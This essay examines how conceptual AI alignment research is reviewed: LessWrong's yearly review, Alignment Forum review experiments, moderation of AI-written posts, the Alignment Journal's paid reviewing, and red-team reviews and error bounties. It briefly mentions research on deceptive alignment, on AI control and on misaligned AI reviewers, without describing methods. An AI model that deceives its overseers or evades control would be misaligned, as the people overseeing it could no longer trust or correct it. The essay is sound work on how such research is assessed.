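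*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) reports that users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024. Of those, 196 received a review and finished with a positive vote total, and 50 entered the collection. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, though only 135 of the voters cast six or more votes. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI went to commissioned reviewers, won first place and had six posts in the top 50.

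Reviewing has long been the weak stage. Halfway through the second yearly review, *Review Voting Thread* reported 121 nominated posts but only 51 reviews. During the 2024 round, organisers extended the discussion stage because the leading posts were getting too little thorough evaluation. *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* asked particularly for critical reviews.

The rules discourage critical reviews. A post needs one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review of a bad post helps it advance. A user suggested letting reviewers mark their reviews as critical so they wouldn't count towards this requirement. An organiser replied that any review also puts the post back on the front page, where its admirers may see it and vote for it.

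Another commenter wanted a separate search for posts that were popular but badly wrong, because the present process is meant to find good posts and includes no attempt to falsify them. One reply was that readers can already find such posts by comparing karma with the review results. But a popular post may do badly in the review because people found a mistake, because it went out of date, or because nobody reviewed it, and the comparison alone doesn't show which.

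The review does keep criticism visible. If a critical review gets at least 10 karma, LessWrong displays a line from it wherever the site features the post. Readers who skim the collection can therefore see that someone disputes, for example, a winning post on AI control, whereas few journals print an objection beside the title of a paper they have honoured.

### Two attempts at closer review

In February 2021 three Alignment Forum members, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, tried to review posts as carefully as a good journal would. Shimi asked for posts to review in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021). The group wanted to know what treating review as a job would add to ordinary comments, and whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work. They hoped eventually to write guidelines for an official review process. Many of the suggestions came from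 authors who wanted their own posts reviewed, so the experiment drew on people who welcomed criticism.

The first post they reviewed was by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later reviewed Carlsmith's work. In it, he asked what people could build with the AI techniques of 2020 if they had a trillion times more computing power. Ajeya Cotra's well-known report had implied a 50% chance that this would be enough for AI that transforms the world. Kokotajlo described five systems that this much computing power might allow, including a simulation of evolution, and argued that the chance should be much higher. If so, he concluded, people should expect transformative AI sooner.

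Shimi's *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* describes the scenarios as worrying but argues that the post relies on an undefended assumption that people could soon get 12 orders of magnitude more computing power. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he neither made nor believed that assumption. His argument was about how to spread probability across smaller increases.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that 6 orders of magnitude are enough, a 30% chance that it takes 7 to 12, and a 50% chance that it takes more. Kokotajlo's scenarios persuade them to cut that 50% to 20%. If they raise the other two figures in proportion, the chance that 6 are enough rises to 32%. An increase of 6 orders of magnitude might come fairly soon.

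Shimi agreed that he had misread a key sentence but still didn't see why scenarios that need 12 orders of magnitude should change anyone's mind about 6. Another participant explained the doubt with two coins. You score 1 if the first lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3, but the chance of scoring 1 stays at 50%, and the probability of scoring 3 all moves to 2. Similarly, the person above might leave the first figure at 20% and raise only the middle one, to 60%. Kokotajlo granted that this could happen in principle but thought it would take unjustified confidence that the answer lay between 7 and 12.

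Public reply worked well here. Within one discussion, the participants corrected a misreading and found a narrower question on which they actually disagreed. A journal referee might have rejected the post over an assumption the author hadn't made, leaving the author to persuade the editor privately.

The correction didn't spread far, though. In January 2023 an organiser of the yearly review gave Shimi's group a prize and highlighted their critique. After Kokotajlo complained, the organiser conceded that the main objection had misdescribed the post and admitted not having read enough of the earlier exchange. Ordinary readers probably miss many more such replies, since even an organiser awarding prizes for reviews missed this one.

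In the second review, Perret examined a research agenda by Abram Demski, who had defended functional decision theory against MacAskill. Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms from human feedback even when no piece of feedback is fully reliable, as children learn a language without a perfect rulebook. Perret objected that language has no single correct usage to aim at, since the norms of journalism and fiction conflict. He also said that Demski hadn't explained in the post why its requirements mattered for safety, though Demski did so in a later post. These are useful comments on the example and the framing. But Perret didn't work through the technical argument at the end of the post, and he recommended moving it to a separate post for a different audience.

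During LessWrong's yearly review of posts from 2021, one of the site's organisers invited alignment researchers to use the process as a substitute for the peer review many of them said they wanted. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts. The organiser named Rohin Shah as someone who wanted more review, but Shah replied that his opinion was mixed.

Shah thought much alignment writing was confused or asserted its conclusions without arguing for them. But he expected reviewers to miss the same problems and to repeat old disagreements about which research is worthwhile, instead of examining details. He also doubted that typical commenters knew enough machine learning to judge the details of technical papers. Buck Shlegeris, another experienced alignment researcher, also doubted that reviewers would do better than authors.

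One reader answered that reviewers needn't be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but didn't change his prediction. Both positions are reasonable. If a reviewer notices 40% of errors and has blind spots unrelated to the author's, the reviewer will find 40% of the errors the author missed. The reviewer will find fewer if both learned the subject from the same posts.

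Shah was already reviewing colleagues' papers privately. He guessed that public reviews would take about ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. A forum that wants his detailed comments may therefore do better to ask to publish his private reviews than to ask for polished ones.

### Forums or academic review?

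Forums have several advantages over journals. A post can get an expert objection within hours, while philosophy journals often take months. Critics choose what to read, so they tend to care about the subject, and nobody has to persuade a reluctant referee to review it. Authors can reply in public and revise at once. Kokotajlo, for example, added memory and bandwidth to his imagined resources after early readers pointed out that some scenarios would need them. The yearly review also lets people return to an argument when they know more about AI than its first readers did, whereas no journal routinely reopens its acceptances.

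*Nature*'s 2006 trial shows that allowing public comment on a website isn't enough to produce it. The forums have done better because their users already like to argue with one another. This also causes their main weakness, since people who spend years in the same discussions come to share assumptions.

David Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave the academic view in a 2023 blog essay. In his account, peer review works because editors independent of the author choose specialists, who write anonymously and can stop a paper from appearing until the author fixes it. Forum comments lack almost all of this. Whoever is interested posts them after publication, usually under a name the author will recognise, and the author can ignore them. Thorstad makes the same complaint about the reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned, because the funder was almost certain to publish the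 reports anyway. As a result, he writes, most scholars neither read nor engage with this work.

His evidence that peer review works is mixed. He cites a survey in which 89% of authors said that review had improved their last published paper, but authors whose papers were accepted had reason to be satisfied. He also cites a study of four leading economics journals, in which papers with stronger recommendations from referees later received more citations. This modestly supports the validity of referees' judgments, subject to the usual doubts about citations. His best point, which doesn't depend on this evidence, is that referees who disagree about a paper's merit can still make its author repair a faulty step in the argument, and a forum has no way to do that.

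A doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had already made a more sweeping argument on the same forum, and got a livelier response. It runs roughly as follows:

- when many people have tried hard to answer a practical question about how to organise society, outsiders should trust the conventional answer;
- how to find the truth together is such a question, and the conventional answer is peer review at respected venues;
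- votes and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum don't count as peer review at respected venues;
- so funders and policymakers should rely on peer-reviewed work, while researchers treat forum posts as a source of ideas to develop into papers.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is doubtful here. Universities may have adopted peer review because it is accurate, but its spread could also mean that they copied prestigious institutions or needed a convenient way to choose whom to promote. The second premise is also broader than it looks. To include Einstein, whose work spread without modern refereeing, the student counts a theory as peer-reviewed if everyone able to understand it agrees that it is correct. Physicists reached that agreement after publication, much as a forum might. The student's remaining complaint, about who takes part and whether they ever reach a conclusion,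 is fair. The student points out that when an author and a critic are still arguing after six replies, the post normally stands and almost nobody reads the debate.

The conclusion is more moderate than the premises. It lets researchers take unreviewed arguments seriously while asking people with power to wait. The downside of waiting depends on how long they wait and whether suitable referees exist. The student thinks such referees do exist, having published in a peer-reviewed magazine an argument that advanced AI would, under certain conditions, probably kill everyone.

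The replies to one student's complaint showed both the strengths and the weaknesses of a forum. The student complained that the community had ignored a paper proving that a certain kind of agent, with one setting high enough, wouldn't aim to kill everyone. The paper's post on the Alignment Forum had only 22 upvotes and one comment. In the most popular reply, a reader who knew the paper objected that its assumptions were too strong for the result to matter much, but agreed that few people in the community had the background to follow it. The student answered that the reply got an assumption wrong, because the proof required nothing of the agent's human mentor, who could be "a two-year-old or a corpse". The reader edited the comment to record the dispute but stood by its main point.

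Most voters presumably didn't know the mathematics needed to check who was right about the mentor, but their votes put one side of this technical dispute at the top of the page. A journal editor would have sent the question to someone who could answer it.

Forums also offer little certification, but their ideas can still have influence elsewhere. Lightcone Infrastructure (2025), the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, wrote in a fundraising appeal that ideas from LessWrong had clearly and heavily influenced leaders at at least four of the five biggest AI companies. It also noted that the site took AI, the COVID pandemic and cryptocurrency seriously before most people did. This list does not include misses, and noticing a subject early is different from being right about it. But if the claim of influence is even partly true, errors on LessWrong matter more than its academic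 standing suggests.

### AI-written posts

Forums depend on readers' willingness to try an unknown author, and AI-written posts are reducing that willingness. Raemon reports in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day send LessWrong a post about an "emergent" process they believe they have discovered while talking to a chatbot. That is 3,650 to 7,300 posts a year, about as many as the whole site published in 2024. Lightcone wrote that new content more than tripled during 2025, that much of it broke the rules on AI writing, and that enforcing those rules took drastically more work.

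LessWrong tightened its rules on text from language models in 2026. Under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, authors must put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised into a block that names the model. Code, light editing and help with research are exempt. Software estimates how much of the remaining text is machine-written and rejects posts above a threshold, including those by established users, whom moderators had treated more leniently.

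The moderators' reason matters for review because a reader who asks an author "Why are you so confident in this premise?" can get a useful answer only if the author held that belief. If a model chose the words, the author may reread them and find that they aren't confident at all. The exchange between Shimi and Kokotajlo would have been useless if neither had meant the sentences in dispute.

Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that the rule lumps together very different uses. He often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it and then edits the result, and he didn't want to label several widely read posts as machine-written. Moderators answered that those posts were fine and that their detector had given them a score of zero. The rule as written was evidently stricter than the moderators intended. Another critic feared that labels would drive away people experimenting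 with automated alignment research, because even their good work would face readers' prejudice.

The EA Forum chose to label AI-written posts rather than reject them. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but careful people disclosed trivial help while others claimed to have heavily edited posts that they had barely touched. Since July 3, 2026, a commercial detector called Pangram has sorted posts into four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written. Moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label.

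Labels haven't satisfied everyone. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader says 15 to 20 new posts appear each day, many of them long, vague and apparently written without human thought. The reader wants to give newcomers a chance but can no longer find the real ones. A commenter who works more than 60 hours a week replied that they often wouldn't write up their ideas without AI help.

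The flood of AI-written posts is especially harmful for conceptual work, because it takes a long time to tell a weak argument in fluent prose from a strong one. A detector can't help with that, since it estimates whether an AI wrote the text, not whether the conclusion follows. Neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum seems to have published figures on whether its new rules have reduced moderators' work. Automatic rejection probably saves LessWrong's staff some reading, but they have also offered to check heavily edited posts individually before publication, and the EA Forum's moderators handle disputes over labels by hand.

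## A dedicated alignment journal with paid reviewers

The organisers of ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical and conceptual alignment research, have tried to build a venue that combines the speed of forums with the certification of journals. They started with a small volume of conference papers and then offered to pay reviewers. In 2026, people from the same circle launched the Alignment Journal.

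### From conference papers to a journal

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference, held in Berkeley in 2024. The organisers randomly assigned two reviews to each person who submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025). The organisers were happy with the number and quality of submissions but found it hard to apply a consistent standard. For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, they aimed to finish reviewing within two months, offered to pay reviewers, and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a public summary.

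MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a permanent successor in *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*. They wanted work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference, and they hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. The journal began inviting selected authors in September 2026. It opened to everyone on October 22, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*.

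At launch, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and no published ones. Three are mathematical. One gives conditions under which a panel of misaligned AI reviewers can still safely approve another AI's actions, one models how optimising for an imperfect version of human values leads to catastrophe, and one proves that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their environment. The fourth surveys the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Together they needed nine reviewers and had three, two of them on the survey. These figures are from launch day, so they are weak evidence of how fast the journal will find reviewers.

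### How review works

Eight senior editors decide scholarly questions. One of them supervises each manuscript but usually assigns an action editor, who runs the review much as an area chair does at a conference. If a paper survives desk rejection, the journal posts its title and abstract on the home page, where any researcher can volunteer to review it. The editor judges volunteers on their expertise, like any other candidate, and will typically invite at most one reviewer suggested by the author. The physics journal *SciPost Physics* also publishes a list of papers under review and invites any researcher to send a report.

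Volunteers whom the editor accepts are paid to review, which is a stronger incentive than *Nature* offered commenters in 2006. This could help an editor find a competent critic outside the usual group of reviewers, although volunteers may have unusually strong opinions about the author or the topic.

Under plans the Alignment Journal published in April 2026, reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss the paper privately with its author. They can ask the author to clear up a misunderstanding before writing a full report, which might have helped when Open Philanthropy had MIRI's work reviewed in 2016. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. Authors therefore can't use the names to pressure reviewers before the decision, as some people did after the OpenReview leak.

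If the journal rejects the paper, the reviewers' names and the discussion stay private. The managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, accept that a reviewer could unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out. The author is also somewhat exposed, because readers who saw the paper listed can infer that it failed but can't see why. This arrangement may make reviewers harsher, since they can be publicly blamed for helping to accept a bad paper but not for helping to reject a good one. Signed reviews in the medical trials were somewhat kinder, but in those trials authors learned the reviewer's name whatever the recommendation.

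The journal requires a public preprint but makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't permit. An author whose essay arXiv rejects as a position paper can therefore still submit it, and acceptance by the journal might then satisfy arXiv's requirement for peer review.

### What a reviewer abstract adds

The journal plans to publish each paper with two abstracts, the author's own and a reviewer abstract, which it now calls a "review summary". ODYSSEY tried this first with Abram Demski's paper on updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Daniel Herrmann wrote and signed the reviewer abstract.

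| | Demski's abstract | Herrmann's reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Improve on earlier proofs that UDT would choose itself, which needed strong assumptions | Define a "fair" decision problem, and show when an agent using UDT would not want to modify itself |
| Method | Let the agent communicate with itself across different moments, which relieves the pressure to self-modify | Separate the agent's interior, its boundary and its environment, and specify what communication a fair problem must allow |
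| Results | Not stated | On certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers self-modification; a second theorem gives conditions that justify the trust |
| Weaknesses | Not stated | Strong assumptions, dense formalism and unsurprising proofs; instances of the agent must recognise one another |
| Suitable readers | Not stated | People interested in UDT or in how to evaluate decision theories |

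Herrmann thought the definition of fairness might be the paper's more important contribution, but Demski's abstract doesn't mention it. Someone following the dispute over FDT would want to know about it, because the two sides disagree about which test cases should count against a theory. Herrmann also warned that Demski had tailored the framework to UDT, which limits its use for comparing UDT with its rivals. Finally, Herrmann wrote that the new proofs rely on strong assumptions, as the old ones did, though a reader of Demski's abstract could easily think otherwise.

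Readers can use these points without trusting Herrmann's taste. Reviewers had instructions to leave out any overall verdict and to describe specific deficiencies instead of calling something weak.

The typical reviewer abstract may be worse than the three examples, which the managing editors chose to illustrate the idea's value. Authors who can't get the wording changed may withdraw the paper, which gives reviewers a reason to be tactful. The organisers had worried about conflict over the wording but saw very little, which could mean that the criticism was fair or that it was mild. It wasn't always mild, since an anonymous reviewer called another paper's main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results".

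A single summary can also hide disagreement, such as the contradiction between the two outside reviewers of MIRI's *Asymptotic Convergence*. An editor could ask whoever writes the reviewer abstract to report any dispute that the discussion did not settle.

### What reviewers would earn

The managing editors offered a starting formula for pay and expect to revise it. In dollars, it is

$$\text{pay}=q(100+20n)+100w+300a.$$

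Here $n$ is the number of pages without appendices, and $w$ is the number of weeks by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline. The multiplier $q$ is 2 for an "excellent" review and 1 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract. Someone who writes an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early, and then the reviewer abstract, would earn

$$2(100+400)+200+300=1500.$$

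A standard review of the same paper, one week early, would earn $600.

ODYSSEY's rates were lower and ignored length and speed. A useful review earned $200, an excellent one $400 and a reviewer abstract another $100. With 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300, the planned cost was

$$2.5\times300+100=850$$

dollars per paper. An average of $300 implies that half the reviews were excellent. For the same mix of reviews on a 20-page paper, the new formula gives $2.5\times750+300=2175$ dollars before any speed bonus, or about 2.6 times as much. The managing editors consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. When they published these figures in April 2026, they had not yet issued the ODYSSEY payments or asked participants what they thought of them.

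Evidence from other fields suggests that paying reviewers makes them faster and more willing to review, though how much is unclear. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* cites a study by Thompson and colleagues in which paying referees reduced the median time to a first response from 90 days to 70. The share of responses that took more than six months fell from 16% to 1%. The study couldn't compare the quality of paid and unpaid reports. *When peer review drags on* (2026) describes pilot schemes that persuaded more people to review but barely shortened the wait. In a field with few qualified reviewers, getting more of them to agree to review would help more than getting faster reviews.

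Some of the people the journal most needs can't accept payment, including many government employees, such as staff at the UK AI Security Institute, and many foreign students on education visas. The journal will offer to donate their fees to charity, which its managing editors admit is a much weaker incentive. The speed bonus may also reward the wrong stage, because the proposed formula pays extra only for an early report. At ODYSSEY, reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors afterwards.

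### Can editors recognise an excellent review?

An "excellent" rating for a review of a 20-page paper is worth $500 to the reviewer. The managing editors would let the editor, the authors or the other reviewers judge the review's quality. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people in these roles judged reviews at NeurIPS 2022.

They took one review from each of ten papers and padded these reviews from an average of 268 words to 755. The padding added no information. It repeated the review's own summary, copied in the paper's abstract, or wrote out answers that the reviewer had already given by ticking boxes. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers and meta-reviewers (NeurIPS's equivalent of action editors) to read either the original or the padded version of one review, along with the paper. None had handled that paper at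 the conference.

The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, and the originals averaged 3.73. When one person rated the padded version and another rated the original, the padded one scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The evaluators were most misled about coverage, even though the padded reviews covered nothing new. Meta-reviewers showed a smaller bias (0.39 points) than reviewers (0.58), but there were too few meta-reviewers to be sure the difference is real.

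Authors were much worse judges of review quality. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs of reviews in which the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews in each pair were similar in length, and non-authors had rated them about equally good. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average. A journal that lets authors influence pay would therefore be rewarding reviewers for favourable reviews. It would also learn little from author satisfaction, one of the measures MacKinlay and Riedel promised to publish, because satisfaction would probably rise with the acceptance rate.

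Evaluators also disagreed with one another about as often as reviewers of papers do. The researchers divided the variation in ratings into differences between the reviews, each evaluator's general harshness, and a remainder. If the reviews' share is 1, harshness contributes 0.458 for meta-reviewers and the remainder is 1.467. The reliability of one meta-reviewer's rating is then

$$\frac{1}{1+0.458+1.467}\approx0.34.$$

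Two editors with this reliability would agree on only about 61% of bonus decisions, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that editors rate half of all reviews excellent, as ODYSSEY's budget implies, and that the ratings follow a bell curve.

The journal's editors might judge reviews better than the NeurIPS evaluators did. Those evaluators knew they were in a study and that their ratings had no consequences, and those who saw padded reviews hadn't followed any discussion of the paper. An action editor who has read the whole exchange should find padding easier to spot. Goldberg and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which reviewers read a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and editors' ratings of the reviews rose somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewers found. So a quality bonus wouldn't go to reviewers at random, but one editor's opinion is too noisy to justify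 doubling someone's pay. A safer scheme would pay the same base rate for every useful review and keep the bonus for specific findings that others can check, such as a gap in a proof, a missing premise or an earlier paper with the same result.

### "Precise enough to be wrong"

Under the scope the Alignment Journal published in September 2026, a submission's main claim should still matter if someone deleted any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The journal's examples are theorems, impossibility results, formal frameworks, protocols with an analysed guarantee, and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong".

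If "wrong" means that evidence could refute the argument today, the standard excludes all speculative claims. A more generous reading requires only that a critic could say what would refute it. Hubinger and colleagues' three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment would then pass, because a deceptive system that lacked any one of them would be a counterexample. Their broader framework is a harder case, because they had no precise general definition of an optimizer. FDT might fail for a similar reason. If it is as vague as MacAskill complained, it makes no definite recommendation in some cases, so it can't be wrong about them.

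The generous reading fits what referees can do, but it conflicts with one of the journal's acceptance criteria. The correctness criterion requires claims to be "worthy of belief" and arguments to be sound. Philosophers call an argument sound only if its reasoning is valid and its premises are true, and nobody can yet certify the premises of an argument about far more capable systems. An author can avoid the conflict by claiming only that the conclusion follows *if* the premises hold, and by stating the doubtful premises in the paper's abstract. The journal already requires authors to display serious caveats that prominently.

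Another criterion is that some alignment researchers should find the paper the most valuable thing they could read now. Applying it means judging the paper's importance, which a small group of reviewers does least reliably.

The journal welcomes negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain why they failed. This is especially useful in a conceptual field, where failed attempts often go unpublished and others may repeat them. The editors will decline agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys without deep synthesis.

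The journal is less likely to publish work at an earlier stage. In a comment on the first announcement, a reader asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, including work that isn't yet clear even to its author. The reader thought most of the key questions in alignment were of this kind, but admitted that such work would be especially hard to review. Riedel answered that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field. He also thought it risky for a new technical journal to publish in fields with less objective criteria, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning." But he saw no point in a journal that excluded "the sort of work that actually matters", and asked for examples of philosophy it ought to publish.

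The reader suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, and linked to some more exploratory essays, but conceded that a journal probably couldn't publish those. Excluding them seems reasonable. Reviewers can do little for an author who is still looking for the question except help find it, and authors can get that help faster on a forum. However, exploratory work may supply the concepts that later papers make precise, and its authors will get neither pay nor credit from the journal.

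The journal's scope now includes decision theory and moral philosophy, and the philosopher Seth Lazar is a senior editor, so the journal at least partly meets Riedel's condition about editors. It won't be clear how the editors apply the standard until they have accepted or rejected some arguments that contain no mathematics.

### Evaluation without acceptance

The Unjournal, founded by the economist David Reinstein, also pays experts to review research but never accepts or rejects a paper. It commissions evaluations of work already online and publishes the reports with numerical ratings and, often, the authors' responses. Authors can submit the same paper to a journal at any time, which lets The Unjournal compare its ratings with journals' later decisions. The Alignment Journal forbids authors to publish the same work in another journal or conference.

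The Unjournal's readers can see objections to weak papers as well as good ones, whereas the Alignment Journal will publish reviewer abstracts only for papers it accepts. The Unjournal's approach would also suit very speculative philosophy, because an evaluator could write that an essay is confused but contains one promising distinction. Nobody would have to certify the essay, so softness would be less of a worry. But an evaluation is less useful than a publication to someone applying for an academic job. Thorstad's complaint about forums also applies, because an author can read the criticism and change nothing.

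Nobody has tested this approach on the kind of work the Alignment Journal wants. The Unjournal's stated focus, in *Research candidates for evaluation*, is economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and policy research, including AI governance. The Alignment Journal is currently unlikely to review governance research, so the two projects barely overlap in subject. They do share people and ideas, since Reinstein co-wrote the journal's launch announcement.

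### Money and a small circle

The Unjournal and the Alignment Journal also share a funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It gave The Unjournal $565,000 in 2023, according to the EA Forum's page on the organisation, and has given the Alignment Journal supplementary support. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the Alignment Journal's first year. One of the journal's aims is to show funders which alignment research is best. If the same few funds pay for the research, the journal and its reviewers, and then treat acceptance as independent evidence about where to spend more, they may be consulting people who already share their views, even if everyone involved is honest. The journal could make any overlap visible by printing each paper's funders next to its own.

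When a reader asked about money from AI companies, Riedel replied that it wasn't worth the risk of bias or the appearance of bias. He was more open to donations from individual employees, though the team had not thought about it much. Riedel works at NTT Research, which supports the journal in kind. AI company staff also have roles at the journal. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser, works on safety at OpenAI. Excluding such people would deprive the journal of many of the best-informed judges, so it needs firm rules about which papers they may handle. In April the managing editors said the conflict-of-interest policy was still undecided. They have since arranged for an adviser without a conflict to hear complaints against editors.

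Reviewer pay adds another conflict of interest, because editors in a small field will often decide whether a friend's review was excellent. The managing editors acknowledge this risk, as well as the suspicion that researchers are pocketing philanthropic money. They could reduce both by publishing what the journal spends on reviews and having a second editor approve every bonus.

The founders want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and the board includes a theoretical neuroscientist, Andrew Saxe, as well as people who have spent years on alignment. But ILIAD remains a sister project, and the people most likely to volunteer already follow alignment research. The number of first-time reviewers from outside the field would be a better sign of progress than the board's variety.

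Riedel's worry about softness, by contrast, favours papers that outsiders will recognise as rigorous. Favouring them may be sensible in the first year, since commenters on the 2021 proposal warned that a new journal would lack prestige, and publishing correct theorems is a fairly safe way to earn some. But competent referees are already easier to find elsewhere for theorems than for prose arguments. If the journal's early papers are nearly all mathematical, its pool of experienced reviewers will be too, and prose arguments will be even harder to place there later. The editors could prevent this by commissioning reviews of two or three well-known conceptual arguments in the first year and publishing the reviewer abstracts whether or not they accept the papers.

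## Red-team review and adversarial collaboration

In red-team review, critics only have to find what is wrong with a paper, whereas a referee for the Alignment Journal helps an editor decide whether to publish it. The name comes from military planning and technology companies, where a red team plays the opponent and attacks a plan before anyone carries it out. Red-team critics don't have to judge whether the work is new or important, so someone who can check a proof but doesn't know the field can still help.

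Two other arrangements aim to produce criticism. The organisers of a criticism prize invite anyone to submit objections and pay for the best ones afterwards, so most entrants earn nothing. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together and agree beforehand on what would count for or against each side. What each arrangement pays for matters a good deal, as does who decides whether an objection succeeds.

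| | What the critic is paid for | Who rules on an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refereeing | Usually unpaid | The editor |
| Red-team review | Looking for faults, sometimes with a bonus for serious ones | Ideally a neutral arbiter |
| Error bounty | Each error, with more for worse ones | Whoever offers the bounty |
| Criticism prize | Being among the best entries | Judges, who compare entries and needn't decide whether any is right |
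| Adversarial collaboration | Nothing that depends on winning | Nobody; the two sides settle the test in advance |

### The 2020 Red Team Challenge

*The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes the best-documented trial, which used a psychology manuscript that Nicholas Coles and three colleagues were ready to submit to a journal. Twenty-two people answered a public call for critics, and the organisers picked one at random for each of five roles: the psychology of emotion, study design, statistics, checking that the code reproduced the results, and a "wildcard". Each critic got $200, three weeks, and full access to the data, materials and code.

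The organisers also gave money to charity for each distinct critical error. They had considered offering co-authorship, but a critic hoping for authorship loses out if their criticism makes the paper unpublishable. Ruben Arslan, another psychologist, read the reports and the authors' replies and ruled on which errors were critical. Coles had picked him partly because he was sceptical of Coles's research plans.

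The critics filed 107 reports, in which Arslan found 18 distinct critical issues. Five were major and earned $100 each. Problems in reproducing the results with the code earned $20, and anything the authors could fix easily earned $10. The total of $660 fits three of the former and ten of the latter:

$$5\times100+3\times20+10\times10=660.$$

Including the critics' fees, the trial cost $1,660, or about $92 per critical issue, not counting Arslan's and the authors' time.

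Two of the major issues were unknown limitations of the experiment's central procedure. Another was a poor calculation of how many participants the study needed. The last two were a wrongly reported test in the supplement and missing information about the sample. Coles and his colleagues held back the manuscript and began a new study to deal with some of the problems.

Lakens and Tiokhin's only firm conclusion is that a red-team review can be done. Nobody sent the same manuscript to ordinary referees, so the trial doesn't show that a red team finds more problems than they would. The researchers under review were also unusually willing to hear criticism.

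The trial does show that critics can come from outside the usual reviewer pool. The wildcard critic, Lubiana, was a doctoral student in bioinformatics who had never refereed a paper and knew no psychology. Lubiana (2020), *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)*, explains that the job would have been impossible if it had included judging the paper's novelty. Lubiana mostly reviewed the code and submitted 11 reports, one of which Arslan counted as a major issue.

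The organisers then started a company, Red Team Market, to sell the service. It completed some projects and made a profit, but too little to employ anyone even part-time, according to Hobma and Gaillard's *JOTE in Conversation*. Tiokhin, who ran it, changed careers in 2022, and nobody took over.

### Bounties for errors in published papers

Software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and Arslan copied the idea for his own publications. His *Bug Bounty Program* lists payments for errors, some capped at one beer, and he judges the claims himself.

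ERROR, a programme based at the University of Bern, pays reviewers to look for errors in highly cited psychology papers. It began in February 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs for four years. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), a reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs per paper plus a bonus for any errors, up to a maximum of 2,500. Authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. ERROR planned to check 100 papers, so its budget would average 2,500 francs per paper.

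The University of Bern's *ERROR* page says that the programme itself rules on how severe an error is. Its published verdicts vary:

- Hehman and colleagues had concluded that white residents' racial prejudice predicted disproportionate police killings of Black people, even after allowing for demographics. The error report for that 2018 paper found that the statistical model hadn't properly allowed for the size of the Black population. In a better model the link with prejudice disappeared, but a link with stereotypes about weapons remained. ERROR called this a major error and recommended a correction.
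- *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* also recommends a correction, for moderate errors that probably changed many results slightly but left the main conclusions standing.
- *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* and *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* describe only minor errors. Cikara and colleagues were already acting on theirs.

ERROR can recommend a correction, but only the journal can issue one. These verdicts are also weak evidence of how common errors are, because authors have to agree to the check. By August 2024 the programme had asked to check 134 papers, and authors had agreed in 17 cases. Most of the other authors never replied, and some no longer had their data or couldn't legally share it. Suitable reviewers were also hard to find. Many were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who take a risk when they criticise established colleagues.

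Bounties would be harder to run for conceptual alignment work. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, who wrote ERROR's first review, told The Transmitter in *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he checked whether the work was correct, rather than picking apart its design and interpretation as a referee would. An arbiter can rule fairly easily on the errors that such a check finds. A conceptual paper contains a few of them, like the doubtful figure of 0.61 in Hubinger and colleagues' paper or the gaps in the proof of MIRI's *Asymptotic Convergence*. But the most important objection is often that a premise is implausible, and the arbiter would have to settle the question the paper is about to decide whether that objection earns a bounty. Bounties for conceptual work would therefore have to be limited to findings that others can check, as the Alignment Journal's bonuses are.

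### How many flaws did the critics miss?

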